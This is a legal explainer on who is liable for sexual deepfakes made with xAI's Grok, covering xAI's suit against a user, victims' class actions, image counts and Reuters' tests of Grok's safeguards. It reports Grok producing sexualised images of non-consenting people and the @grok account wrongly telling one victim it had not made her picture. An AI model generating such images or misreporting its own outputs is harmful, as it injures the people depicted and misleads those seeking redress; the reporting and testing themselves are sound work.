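# Who is liable for Grok's sexual imagery: xAI's suit against a user and the suits against xAI

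## Grok, the company behind it and the ways liability can arise

Grok is an AI chatbot that can also generate and edit pictures. Its maker, Elon Musk's company xAI, sued a user in a Texas federal court on 14 July 2026, alleging that he had broken its terms of service by using Grok to create child sexual abuse material. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) describes the case as one of the first of its kind. Plaintiffs in California and London say that xAI is the party responsible for such images.

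The user, Terry Harwood, was already facing criminal charges in South Carolina. Those charges are allegations, as is most of the content of the civil complaints filed by and against xAI.

### What Grok is and how an image comes out of it

SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, defines Grok as a family of AI models in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its share offering. Most people know Grok as the chatbot that runs on those models. Grok Imagine is the image and video generator. SpaceX put the number of people using Grok's AI features each month at about 117 million in March 2026, out of some 550 million on Grok and the social network X together.

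A user types an instruction (a prompt) and can attach a photograph. The model generates a new image from these, and no employee draws or approves the result. The model may refuse the prompt, or a filter may block the finished image before the user sees it. Grok Imagine has had a looser "Spicy" mode that allowed sexual content. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reported that SpaceX listed the mode among the risks to its business.

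A picture can reach the world by several routes, and people do different things along each of them.

| Route | Who writes the request | Who generates the image | Who publishes it | Whose terms apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's own app or website | The user, in private | xAI's model | Nobody, unless the user shares it | xAI's consumer terms |
| A reply from @grok on X | An X user, in a post | xAI's model | The @grok account, in a public reply | X's terms |
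| An outside app that licenses the model | The app's customer | xAI's model, inside another firm's product | Nobody, unless the customer shares it | The app's own terms for the customer; xAI's enterprise terms for the app maker |

xAI is most directly involved in the harm when Grok posts an edited image as a public reply. From December 2024 paying subscribers could tag @grok in a post and ask it to edit an image, and the result would appear as a public reply, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. A woman who posts an ordinary photograph of herself may therefore find an altered version underneath it, requested by a stranger and posted by the company's own account. X opened image generation to all its users in December 2025, and xAI restricted it again on 8 January 2026.

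It can be unclear who wrote a request. Jess Asato, a British Labour MP who is suing xAI in London, says the company admitted in its defence that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details". Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) also gives xAI's position that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Both statements could be accurate if a user supplied the idea and software then expanded it, and a court would have to decide how much the expansion matters.

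Some people reach Grok's models through outside apps, which puts another business between xAI and the user. Developers connect these apps to the models through a programming interface that SpaceX calls the Grok API. Three Tennessee teenagers who sued xAI in March 2026 allege that a man used such an app to make sexual images of them. Huo (2026), in *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, reported for NPR that he did not use Grok or X. The plaintiffs cite law enforcement as their source that the unnamed app ran on xAI's technology. They say xAI licensed its models to app makers in an attempt to "outsource the liability". In their complaint, quoted in the Associated Press' *Teenagers sue Musk's xAI claiming image generator made sexually explicit images*, they describe the app as "a cut-out or middleman". Their argument depends on xAI's model having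 produced these particular images, which they still have to prove.

The contracts differ in the same way. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which xAI issues under its present trade name, cover individuals who use Grok's app or website. People who use Grok on X must accept X's terms instead. A separate enterprise agreement covers developers, and xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) for business customers is an earlier version of it.

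### The company's names and owners

xAI has changed its name twice and its owner once since the suits began to form, and court papers use whichever name was current or whichever subsidiary the plaintiff chose.

- **March 2023:** Musk founds xAI.
- **28 March 2025:** xAI acquires the company that owns X, so that the image generator and the social network come under one owner.
- **2 February 2026:** SpaceX, which Musk also runs, acquires xAI.
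- **July 2026:** xAI takes the name SpaceXAI.
- **October 2026:** the name changes again, to SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI for short. Musk agreed to the change on 4 October after President Trump had pressed for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). By 27 October the consumer terms named the contracting company as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, of Nevada.

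This report uses the short name xAI for all the legal entities behind Grok. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in Doe v. X.AI, a case in the federal court in San José, names X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC as defendants. So does the Tennessee teenagers' *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in the same court on 16 March. Grok users contracted with X.AI LLC under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) for consumers. The influencer Ashley St. Clair sued the holding company in New York, in the case that Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026) tracks. SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC filed the London defence.

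A company that changes its name is still subject to old claims, but a new parent company does not automatically owe what its subsidiary owes. Three of the San José plaintiffs complain of images from the first five days of January 2026, when xAI already owned X but SpaceX did not yet own xAI.

### Two kinds of image, and the reports about them

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors. US federal law, which still uses the older term "child pornography", covers pictures altered so that an identifiable child appears to take part in sexual conduct, even if the child was never abused on camera. Consent is irrelevant. Knowingly possessing such a picture is a crime, so an image can be illegal even if it never leaves a private Grok session.

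Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is a sexual or nude image of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. For images of adults, liability depends on consent, and many laws apply only once somebody shares the image or threatens to. It is less clear whether images of partly clothed people count. Huo notes that Google, OpenAI and xAI all updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users digitally strip people down to bikinis. Such an image may humiliate its subject but fall outside a statute that covers only nudity or sexual acts.

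A US online service that learns of apparent CSAM on its systems must report it through the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that passes reports on to the police. Federal law does not require the service to search for such material. A report conveys a suspicion and can start an investigation, but it does not establish who made an image or whether the company should have prevented it. The number of reports is also not a count of offenders or victims. A company's handling of reports can itself be disputed, as in the Tennessee case, where new plaintiffs allege that xAI failed to share enough information about an alleged perpetrator with the authorities, according to NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*.

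### What each kind of liability requires

Criminal liability requires a prosecutor to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant committed a forbidden act, usually with a guilty state of mind. Harwood faces a criminal case. Maruf reported for CNN that the authorities in South Carolina arrested him and three other men on multiple counts of alleged sexual exploitation of a minor. A conviction would punish him, but a victim would receive money only if the court also ordered restitution. State of mind is often the hardest part to prove against a company, because prosecutors have to show what people inside it knew or intended.

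The other kinds are civil. A plaintiff generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and the court can award money or order the defendant to do or stop doing something.

**Tort** is the law of civil wrongs between people who may have no contract with each other, which suits someone whose photograph a stranger has altered. Several torts are in play:

- Negligence requires that the defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused harm. The dispute here would be over what a careful developer does before releasing an image model, and what it does after the first complaints.
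- Product liability requires a defect in a product, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning, that caused the harm. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms acting for the Tennessee plaintiffs, accuses xAI of refusing to build in the measures against CSAM that are standard in the industry. The plaintiffs also complain that nothing marked the images as AI-generated. Courts do not all agree that software counts as a "product", so a plaintiff may have to win that point first.
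- Privacy torts require an invasion of something that the law entitles a person to keep private or to control, such as intimate facts or the use of her likeness. English law asks whether she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and xAI denies that anyone has one in an obviously fictitious picture.

A **statutory claim** requires the plaintiff to meet every condition set by a particular act. Asato's data protection claim belongs in this category, alongside her privacy claim. Some statutes favor victims by setting a minimum award, but the claim fails if any condition is unmet, however bad the conduct.

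**Consumer protection** claims require an unfair or deceptive trade practice. Public authorities often bring these cases, and they can challenge how a company sold or described its product without proving who made any one image. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* reported that Baltimore has sued xAI on this basis.

**Contract** liability requires a breach of a binding promise and, if the claimant wants damages, a resulting loss. xAI is suing Harwood on this basis. According to The Next Web, it is asking for an unspecified sum and an order permanently barring him from the platform. Under the current consumer terms, a user accepts responsibility for "User Content", which includes both the user's prompt and Grok's output. But a contract binds only the people who made it. A victim who never used Grok or X has promised xAI nothing, and any damages xAI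 won from Harwood would compensate xAI.

In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 statute, may be another obstacle to many of the civil claims against xAI. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided, so its effect here depends on whether a generated image is the user's content or xAI's.

### Several parties can owe the same victim

A court can hold both the user and the company liable. For example, if a hire firm rents out a van with worn brakes and the customer drives it too fast and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue both. A court might assign 60 per cent of the fault to the driver and 40 per cent to the firm.

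How much the cyclist can collect depends on the US state. Some apply joint and several liability, which lets her collect the whole $100,000 from the hire firm. The firm can then seek $60,000 from the driver. In other states, each wrongdoer owes only its own share, so she collects only $40,000 if the driver has no money. Many states mix the two rules. The cyclist need not take part in the separate dispute between the firm and the driver over who finally bears the cost.

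Liability for Grok's images may fall on the person who typed the prompt, or on xAI for its allegedly weak safeguards. If the image was made through an outside app, that app is a third possible defendant. There may be others. The plaintiffs in the Tennessee case have since added Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion.

The comparison is imperfect in a way that favours xAI. The speeding driver was careless, whereas a person who sets out to make CSAM commits a deliberate crime, and courts sometimes hold that such a crime breaks the chain of causation between an earlier careless act and the harm. xAI's description of Harwood as a man who used false identities and kept trying after Grok refused him fits that argument well. But the chain usually holds if the risk of that crime is what made the earlier act careless. A locksmith who fits a useless lock, for example, cannot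 escape liability just because the burglar committed a crime. This makes another allegation in the Tennessee complaint important, namely that xAI knew Grok would be able to produce sexual images of children and released it anyway.

A contract can also change who bears the final cost. The hire firm's contract might require the driver to repay whatever the firm has to pay out. xAI's terms contain a similar indemnity clause, though whether it binds a given user is in dispute. Such a clause applies only between the company and its customer, so it doesn't reduce the victim's claim against the company.

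## December 2025 to February 2026: the image flood and xAI's first answer

Grok could produce sexual images of recognisable people months before the flood began. xAI launched Grok Imagine in August 2025. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) describes its "Spicy" mode as a way to turn AI-generated images into sexualised video clips. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reports that the tool generally allowed pictures of real people and celebrities, with some extra restrictions of unclear extent. Jess Weatherbed, a reporter for the technology site The Verge, received partly nude videos of a famous singer on her first try, without asking for nudity. RAINN, the largest US organisation against sexual violence, included her account in its warning, *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to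 Sexual Abuse*.

That same month the privacy group EPIC (2025) and 13 other organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, to investigate xAI. The groups acknowledged that Spicy mode did not work on photographs that users uploaded, but warned that it could still generate nude images resembling specific people, including minors. The warning helps a plaintiff show that xAI could have foreseen the harm. But the groups wrote to a regulator, so the plaintiff would still need evidence of when people at xAI learned of the warning.

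### The edit button and the surge

In December 2025 X added an "Edit Image" icon to pictures on the site. Any user could click it on someone else's photograph, type in a change and get the altered picture within seconds. X did not notify the person whose picture it was, and nobody could opt out, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). By 24 December users were complaining about the lack of consent. The next day Musk promoted the tool with the words "Try Grok image edit and video edit" and a harmless demonstration video.

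On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* reports that someone had used Grok to put a bikini on a well-known photograph of the actor Ben Affleck, and Musk asked for his own head in place of Affleck's. He replied "perfect" to the result. He also shared a picture of a SpaceX rocket with an undressed woman's body superimposed on it.

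The number of images then rose about fourteenfold. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports 311,762 images from Grok's account on X in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, or roughly 490,000 a day. The timing suggests that Musk's posts drew people to the feature, but it cannot show how much of the rise he caused, because the edit button was only about a week old and every public reply from @grok also advertised the feature to whoever saw it.

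Many of the requests were to undress people in photographs. According to the German broadcaster DW, Reuters reviewed the public requests made to Grok during a ten-minute period at midday US Eastern time on Friday 2 January. It found 102 attempts to edit photographs so that the people in them would appear to be wearing bikinis. This is a count of requests, not of finished images.

Reuters reported that Musk posted laugh-cry emojis that Friday in response to bikini edits of famous people, including Musk himself. He posted another when a user compared their feed to a bar packed with bikini-clad women. He also shared a picture of a toaster in a bikini with the comment "Not sure why, but I couldn’t stop laughing about this one." Gizmodo dates the toaster post to Friday 2 January, while The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, dates it to Saturday, probably because of the time difference.

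The toaster has no legal significance by itself. The exchange about the crowded feed is more useful to a plaintiff because it suggests that Musk knew how far the trend had spread, but it does not establish that he knew which women had not consented.

### Warnings to users, then a paywall

Musk first addressed illegal images on Saturday 3 January. The day before, India's information technology ministry had ordered X to remove unlawful content, especially content made with Grok, according to Rediff's *Anyone using Grok to make illegal content will* (2026). Soap Central's *We’re not kidding* reproduces the post Musk was replying to, in which a user compared complaints about Grok to "blaming a pen for writing something bad". Musk wrote that "anyone using Grok to make illegal content" would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

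X's safety team repeated the warning and extended it to anyone "using or prompting" Grok. It said X removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police. The team did not apologize for how Grok worked, Ars Technica noted in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*.

The @grok account had meanwhile posted something closer to an admission: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The post is of doubtful value as evidence because a chatbot generates such replies automatically, often after a user has pressed it to apologise. A plaintiff would have to show that someone at xAI wrote or endorsed the words.

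Despite the warnings, governments around the world were protesting by 6 January, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*. On the same day X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and no published figure shows how much of the traffic they accounted for.

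xAI's first restriction came on 8 January, or 9 January in some reports. It limited image generation through the @grok account to people who paid for certain X features. The number of images fell sharply, according to Conger and colleagues. But X's Edit Image button still worked for people who did not pay, as did Grok's own app and website. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said the move placed "an undue burden on the victims". A subscription does make a user easier to trace, because X holds payment details. It does nothing to stop a paying user from making the same picture.

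### The measures of 14 January

On 14 January Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." Reuters' *Musk claims he was unaware X chatbot Grok generated explicit images* (2026) quotes this statement and also reports his point that Grok makes images only when users ask. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, presented the statement alongside his warning of 3 January.

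The two are compatible because the later statement covers only what Musk knew about naked images. A picture of a child in a bikini would not contradict it. A plaintiff could still use the statement to ask what Musk had checked, since he had been answering posts about "inappropriate images" for eleven days.

Later that day X announced stronger measures. Its safety team said the Grok account would no longer alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes, even for paying subscribers, DW reported. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, but did not list those places. Image creation through the Grok account remained a feature for paying subscribers, according to the technology site TechSpot.

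The headline of Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) was broader than X's promise, which covered only "the Grok account". About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that this account largely ignored requests for bikinis but made some milder alterations. Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private.

| Date | What changed | What stayed open |
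|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | xAI launches Grok Imagine with Spicy mode | Spicy mode does not accept uploaded photographs |
| Late December 2025 | X gives every user an Edit Image button | No notice to the person pictured, and no opt-out |
| 8 January 2026 | xAI limits images from @grok to paying users | Edit Image button, Grok's app and website |
| 14 January 2026 | X says @grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing | Grok's app and website |

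### How many images there were

Plaintiffs and states now cite an estimate from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), published on 22 January by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that studies online hate. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had made on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to help classify them. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised. Of these, 101 appeared to show children, or about 0.5 per cent of the sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* also reports these results.

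The Center then applied those shares to all the images. Its totals were 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 that appeared to show children, which means that each sampled picture represents about 231 others like it. The rates follow from the length of the period:

- Eleven days contain 15,840 minutes, and 3,002,712 ÷ 15,840 gives about 190 sexualised images a minute.
- Eleven days contain 950,400 seconds, and 950,400 ÷ 23,338 gives one image appearing to show a child about every 41 seconds.

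These are averages over a period in which the volume changed greatly from day to day. Sampling error could shift the estimate of 3 million by about 1 per cent either way. The estimate for images of children is less certain because it is based on a count of only 101. Its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the Center had classified every picture correctly.

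"Sexualised" is a much wider category than "illegal". The Center's definition, quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, covers photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, or in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing". A picture of an invented adult in a swimsuit would count. The Center did not look at the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many images were edits of real people, whether an original was already sexualised, or whether the person had consented, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Liability for an adult's image will often depend on those facts.

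The figure for children has a similar limit. The Center counted people who looked "clearly under the age of 18", but adults can look younger and children can look older, and an invented person has no actual age. Not every such image is CSAM, since a picture of a child in swimwear may not show sexual conduct. The Center also took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, so it could not have reported how many of the 23,338 images were illegal.

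In other respects, the estimate may understate the harm because it covers only images on X, while the Harwood case and some of the victims' claims concern pictures that people made in private. It also doesn't show how many people were harmed, since one victim may appear in a single image or in thousands.

Other researchers counted different things and got different results. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of all posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics, a Paris-based non-profit, analysed more than 20,000 images for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted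 about 6,700 suggestive or undressing images an hour over one day, compared with an average of 79 an hour for the five other leading sites for such material, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

| Count | Period | What it measured | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
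| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, swimwear included | 65% |
| Genevieve Oh, in Fortune | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexualised content | 85% |

Oh's figures imply about 190,000 images in a day, well under half the daily average in the New York Times count, so her collection may have been incomplete or the day unusually quiet. The two largest counts are close on images of women, however. The Center estimated almost 2 million in eleven days, and the Times count was at least 1.8 million in nine. That agreement has some value in court, because xAI could call the Center a hostile source. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A judge dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January.

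AI Forensics also reported that 2 per cent of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times the Center's share. The 2 per cent includes 18-year-olds and non-sexual images, and an AI model estimated the ages.

On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X. That is about 29 pictures, too few for a precise rate. Engadget reports that some images remained available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts.

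### Reuters tests the new limits

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, tested Grok after X announced the January measures. They uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) appeared on 3 February, and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the detailed results.

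Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82 per cent. In 31 of those cases the reporter had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the purpose was to degrade them. On 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts, or 67 per cent. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything in between. With so few prompts, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

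When Grok produced no such image, it was often unclear why. Sometimes it gave an error message or a picture of someone else. Only seven replies across both rounds described the request as inappropriate.

The reporters also tried the same or nearly the same prompts on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This may be the most useful result for a plaintiff who alleges a defective design, because it suggests that a safer product was technically possible and already on the market. xAI sent Reuters its standard reply to the press, "Legacy Media Lies", and did not answer detailed questions.

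The tests have limits as legal evidence. The people in the photographs were adults who had in fact agreed to take part. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any, so the pictures may fall outside US laws on intimate images. The 98 prompts were written to test the system, so they do not show how often ordinary users made such requests.

The Verge reached a similar result with photographs of one of its male reporters. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok altered them for free in the app, on the website and in its chat window on X. The website did not require an account, which could matter for xAI's contract claims because it is harder to show that someone accepted the terms of service if they never signed up.

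Complaints continued after February. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit AI-generated content was still available on Grok. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026).

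### How each side uses these weeks

xAI's case against users begins with the warning of 3 January. Anyone who made illegal images after that date did so against a public statement by the company's owner as well as against its written rules. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* reprinted the warning in July beside its account of the Harwood suit. The company took the same line in November, when Oregon and Virginia sued it. People who tried to make such material had done so by "deliberately violating our Terms of Service", it said in a statement that Silverman quotes, and it had "acted promptly" to tighten its protections.

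The Reuters tests weaken that account without refuting it. The reporters did not need to hide their purpose, because Grok usually produced the picture even after they told it that the person objected. But the November statement concerned explicit images of minors and real people, which Reuters never requested.

Oregon argues that the company knew of the danger and sold the product as safe, citing the Center's study, Spicy mode and a rise in reports to NCMEC. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said xAI had treated the lack of safety measures as "a feature, not a bug". Techdirt similarly objects that xAI's complaint in the Harwood suit leaves out Musk's own promotion of such edits.

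Musk's promotion is better evidence in cases about adults whose pictures strangers altered on X, because he advertised a tool for editing photographs and joked about bikinis. It has much less to do with the private production of CSAM, which Harwood allegedly carried out and which Musk had publicly called punishable.

A plaintiff's evidence that xAI knew of the problem depends on when the image was made. Musk was answering complaints about the images by 3 January, but the first restriction came five days later. At the Center's average rate, about 273,000 more sexualised images appeared on X each day of the delay. One of the San José plaintiffs posted a photograph on 4 January and found two altered versions the next day, according to KQED. He can argue that xAI already knew of the problem and had left the feature running. A plaintiff whose image dates from 1 January would have to rely more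 on the warnings of August 2025 and the complaints of late December.

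## January to August 2026: victims sue xAI

Ashley St. Clair sued xAI on 15 January 2026, the day after X announced its stronger limits on Grok. Three proposed class actions and a group of suits in Arkansas followed. In each case someone else had typed the request, so the plaintiffs had to identify something xAI itself did wrong. They accuse it of designing an unsafe tool, posting the pictures, producing them on its servers, profiting from them or training its model on images of abuse.

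Most of the facts are still allegations. The rulings reported up to August dealt with emergency orders, anonymity and where the cases should be tried, not with whether xAI was liable.

### St. Clair: images after a request to stop

St. Clair is a conservative influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children. She told Fortune (2026) that X users were turning pictures from her profile into sexual images. Some of the original photographs showed her as a child, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). She says she asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed.

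She says X then promised not to let anyone use or alter her pictures without her consent, according to a news report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. She alleges that degrading images continued to appear, and that X retaliated by removing her premium subscription and verification mark and by stopping her from earning money on an account with a million followers.

Her claims include defects in design, manufacturing and marketing, as well as negligence and unjust enrichment, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). She also claims that xAI created a public nuisance. The design claim fits the facts best. Under New York law, such a claim generally depends on whether a safer design was feasible, and the refusals that Reuters later got from three rival chatbots would help her show that it was.

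A manufacturing defect usually means that one unit differs from the maker's design. This fits software awkwardly because every user gets the same model. The claim could still help her if xAI argues that it designed Grok to refuse such requests, because the images would then be evidence that Grok did not work as designed. A marketing defect usually means a missing or inadequate warning, but a warning to Grok's users would not necessarily have protected the people in their photographs.

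In a statement quoted by Newsday, St. Clair refers to "xAI's role in creating and distributing these digitally altered images". Her complaint, quoted by The Verge Today, calls material that Grok generates and publishes "xAI's own creation". Her lawyers use that description to argue that Section 230 does not protect the company.

St. Clair's best evidence may be the complaints she made before suing. Most victims can show only that xAI knew of a general problem, but she says the company's social network knew about her in particular and promised to act. If Grok made the later images after that promise, xAI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen them, even though other people typed the requests.

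She filed in a New York state court, and xAI moved the case to federal court in Manhattan the same day. The judge denied her request for an immediate order against the company but told xAI to explain why he should not grant one, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). By 8 July he had refused to pause the transfer of her case to Texas, where xAI had separately sued her for breach of contract. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that she had asked a federal appeals court to intervene and was awaiting its answer.

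### Doe v. X.AI: pictures posted by Grok's own account

The first proposed class action, Doe v. X.AI, was filed in federal court in San José on 23 January. Its original plaintiff had posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January. The next morning she found that the @grok account had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. Nothing on the picture marked it as AI-generated.

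She reported it to X, which at first refused to remove it. She also complained to Grok, which replied that it had not made the picture and could not edit images. X removed the post on the third day, after more than 100 people had seen it. By then she had missed about five hours of work without pay, according to the January *Class Action Complaint*.

Her lawyers make eleven claims. Two concern product defects and four concern privacy or the use of her likeness. The others are negligence, public nuisance, defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress and unfair competition.

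They identify four faults in Grok's design: it lacked safeguards to ensure that the person pictured had consented, it turned requests into sexualised images, it posted the results publicly, and it could not delete its posts when the person pictured asked. The last two faults are useful to the plaintiff because xAI could have fixed them without a perfect filter. For example, if Grok had sent the edited picture privately to whoever requested it, more than 100 people would not have seen it in her replies.

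The complaint also lists safeguards that the plaintiff says are standard in the industry:

- removing sexual and abusive material from the training data
- paying outside experts to look for weaknesses before release
- screening users' prompts
- giving the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, against such images
- checking each finished image before anyone sees it

She alleges that xAI omitted these measures or applied them badly. Her best evidence is the system prompt, because xAI published it. It placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless other instructions applied. A separate safety prompt prohibited creating CSAM, but the plaintiff says it did not prohibit deepfakes of women. She also cites a senior employee who posted on 24 July 2025, eleven days before Grok Imagine came out, that xAI "urgently" needed people for its safety team.

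California product law would help her in two ways. It lets bystanders sue over a defective product, so she need not have used the image tool herself. Under one of the state's tests for a design defect, once she shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But product liability developed mainly around physical injury and property damage, and she is suing over distress, lost privacy and lost wages. xAI can argue that the doctrine does not cover such losses on their own.

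Federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the earlier product was defective, which restricts how victims can use the limits that xAI introduced in January as evidence. A plaintiff can use them to show that a safer design was possible, but only if xAI disputes that.

Publication is the basis of the defamation claim. The plaintiff has to prove that the picture conveyed something false about her and that viewers took it as real. xAI could argue that many viewers would know the picture was fake because it appeared as a reply to another user's request. That context is lost when somebody saves the picture and posts it elsewhere.

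Her claims over the use of her likeness depend on whether xAI used it to sell something. If a business knowingly does so without the person's consent, a California statute entitles her to the greater of $750 or her actual damages, plus any profits from that use. A class of 10,000 people would therefore receive at least $7.5 million. The complaint calls the weeks when every X user could edit images a "free trial" that xAI ended on 8 January by asking for a subscription. But Grok made her picture during the free period, so she must link it to later sales. Showing that xAI hoped the feature would attract customers may not be enough.

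The complaint overstates its case when it alleges that requests "did not slow down" after the subscription requirement. It cites an estimate of 1,500 deepfakes an hour on 9 January. A few days earlier, Genevieve Oh had counted about 6,700 suggestive or undressing images an hour. The two counts may use different definitions, but they don't support the claim that the restriction had no effect.

Three more people have since joined the case. One woman says Grok posted at least six altered images of her within two days of her posting a photograph on 1 January, according to KQED. Another is the man who found two altered images on 5 January. The fourth plaintiff alleges that someone used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. Those images did not appear on X, so the posting theory does not help her and she has to rely more on the tool's design.

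xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to transfer it to Texas. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 3509(k), halts a child victim's civil claim for injury while a prosecution over the same events is pending. The prosecution of a user can therefore delay a claim against the company, even though the two cases concern different defendants.

### The order allowing pseudonyms

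xAI also tried to make the four plaintiffs use their real names. Federal courts normally expect plaintiffs to do so, but a judge can allow pseudonyms after weighing the risk of harm to the plaintiff against the public interest and any unfairness to the defendant.

In May xAI's lawyers argued against letting the plaintiffs use pseudonyms. *xAI Asks Court to Strip Alleged Grok Deepfake Nudes Victims of Anonymity* quotes a filing in which they said there was "nothing inherently stigmatizing" about revealing that a deepfake of a particular person existed if the image itself stayed under seal. According to Internet Cases, they also argued that pseudonyms would complicate witness interviews and raise costs, and that the public had an interest in knowing who was suing. In a separate motion they asked the court to make one of the four plaintiffs use her real name.

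Judge Pitts rejected these requests on 30 July. He found that the plaintiffs reasonably feared harm and retaliation if they had to reveal their names (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, Law360).

The order lets a victim bring this claim without permanently linking her name to the image. Sealing the picture would not have done that, because anyone who searched for her name would still learn that the image existed and might look for copies. The order does not decide whether xAI harmed anyone.

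### Doe 1 v. X.AI: production and possession on xAI's servers

Three Tennessee teenagers filed a suit over CSAM on 16 March, also in San José. One of them had received an anonymous warning in December 2025 that sexual images of her were online. The plaintiffs allege that a man altered ordinary photographs of them and traded the results with other users for sexual images of other minors. One plaintiff found files showing at least 18 more girls. Police arrested the man in late December.

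He allegedly used an outside app that ran on xAI's technology. The March *Class Action Complaint* argues that xAI is responsible because the image was made on its servers. It reasons that a company with a valuable private model keeps it on its own servers, because anyone who received a copy could reproduce it. A request through an outside app would therefore still go to xAI's servers, where the plaintiffs say the lawful photograph was turned into CSAM. On this account, xAI produced the image, possessed it at least briefly and distributed it to the customer through the app.

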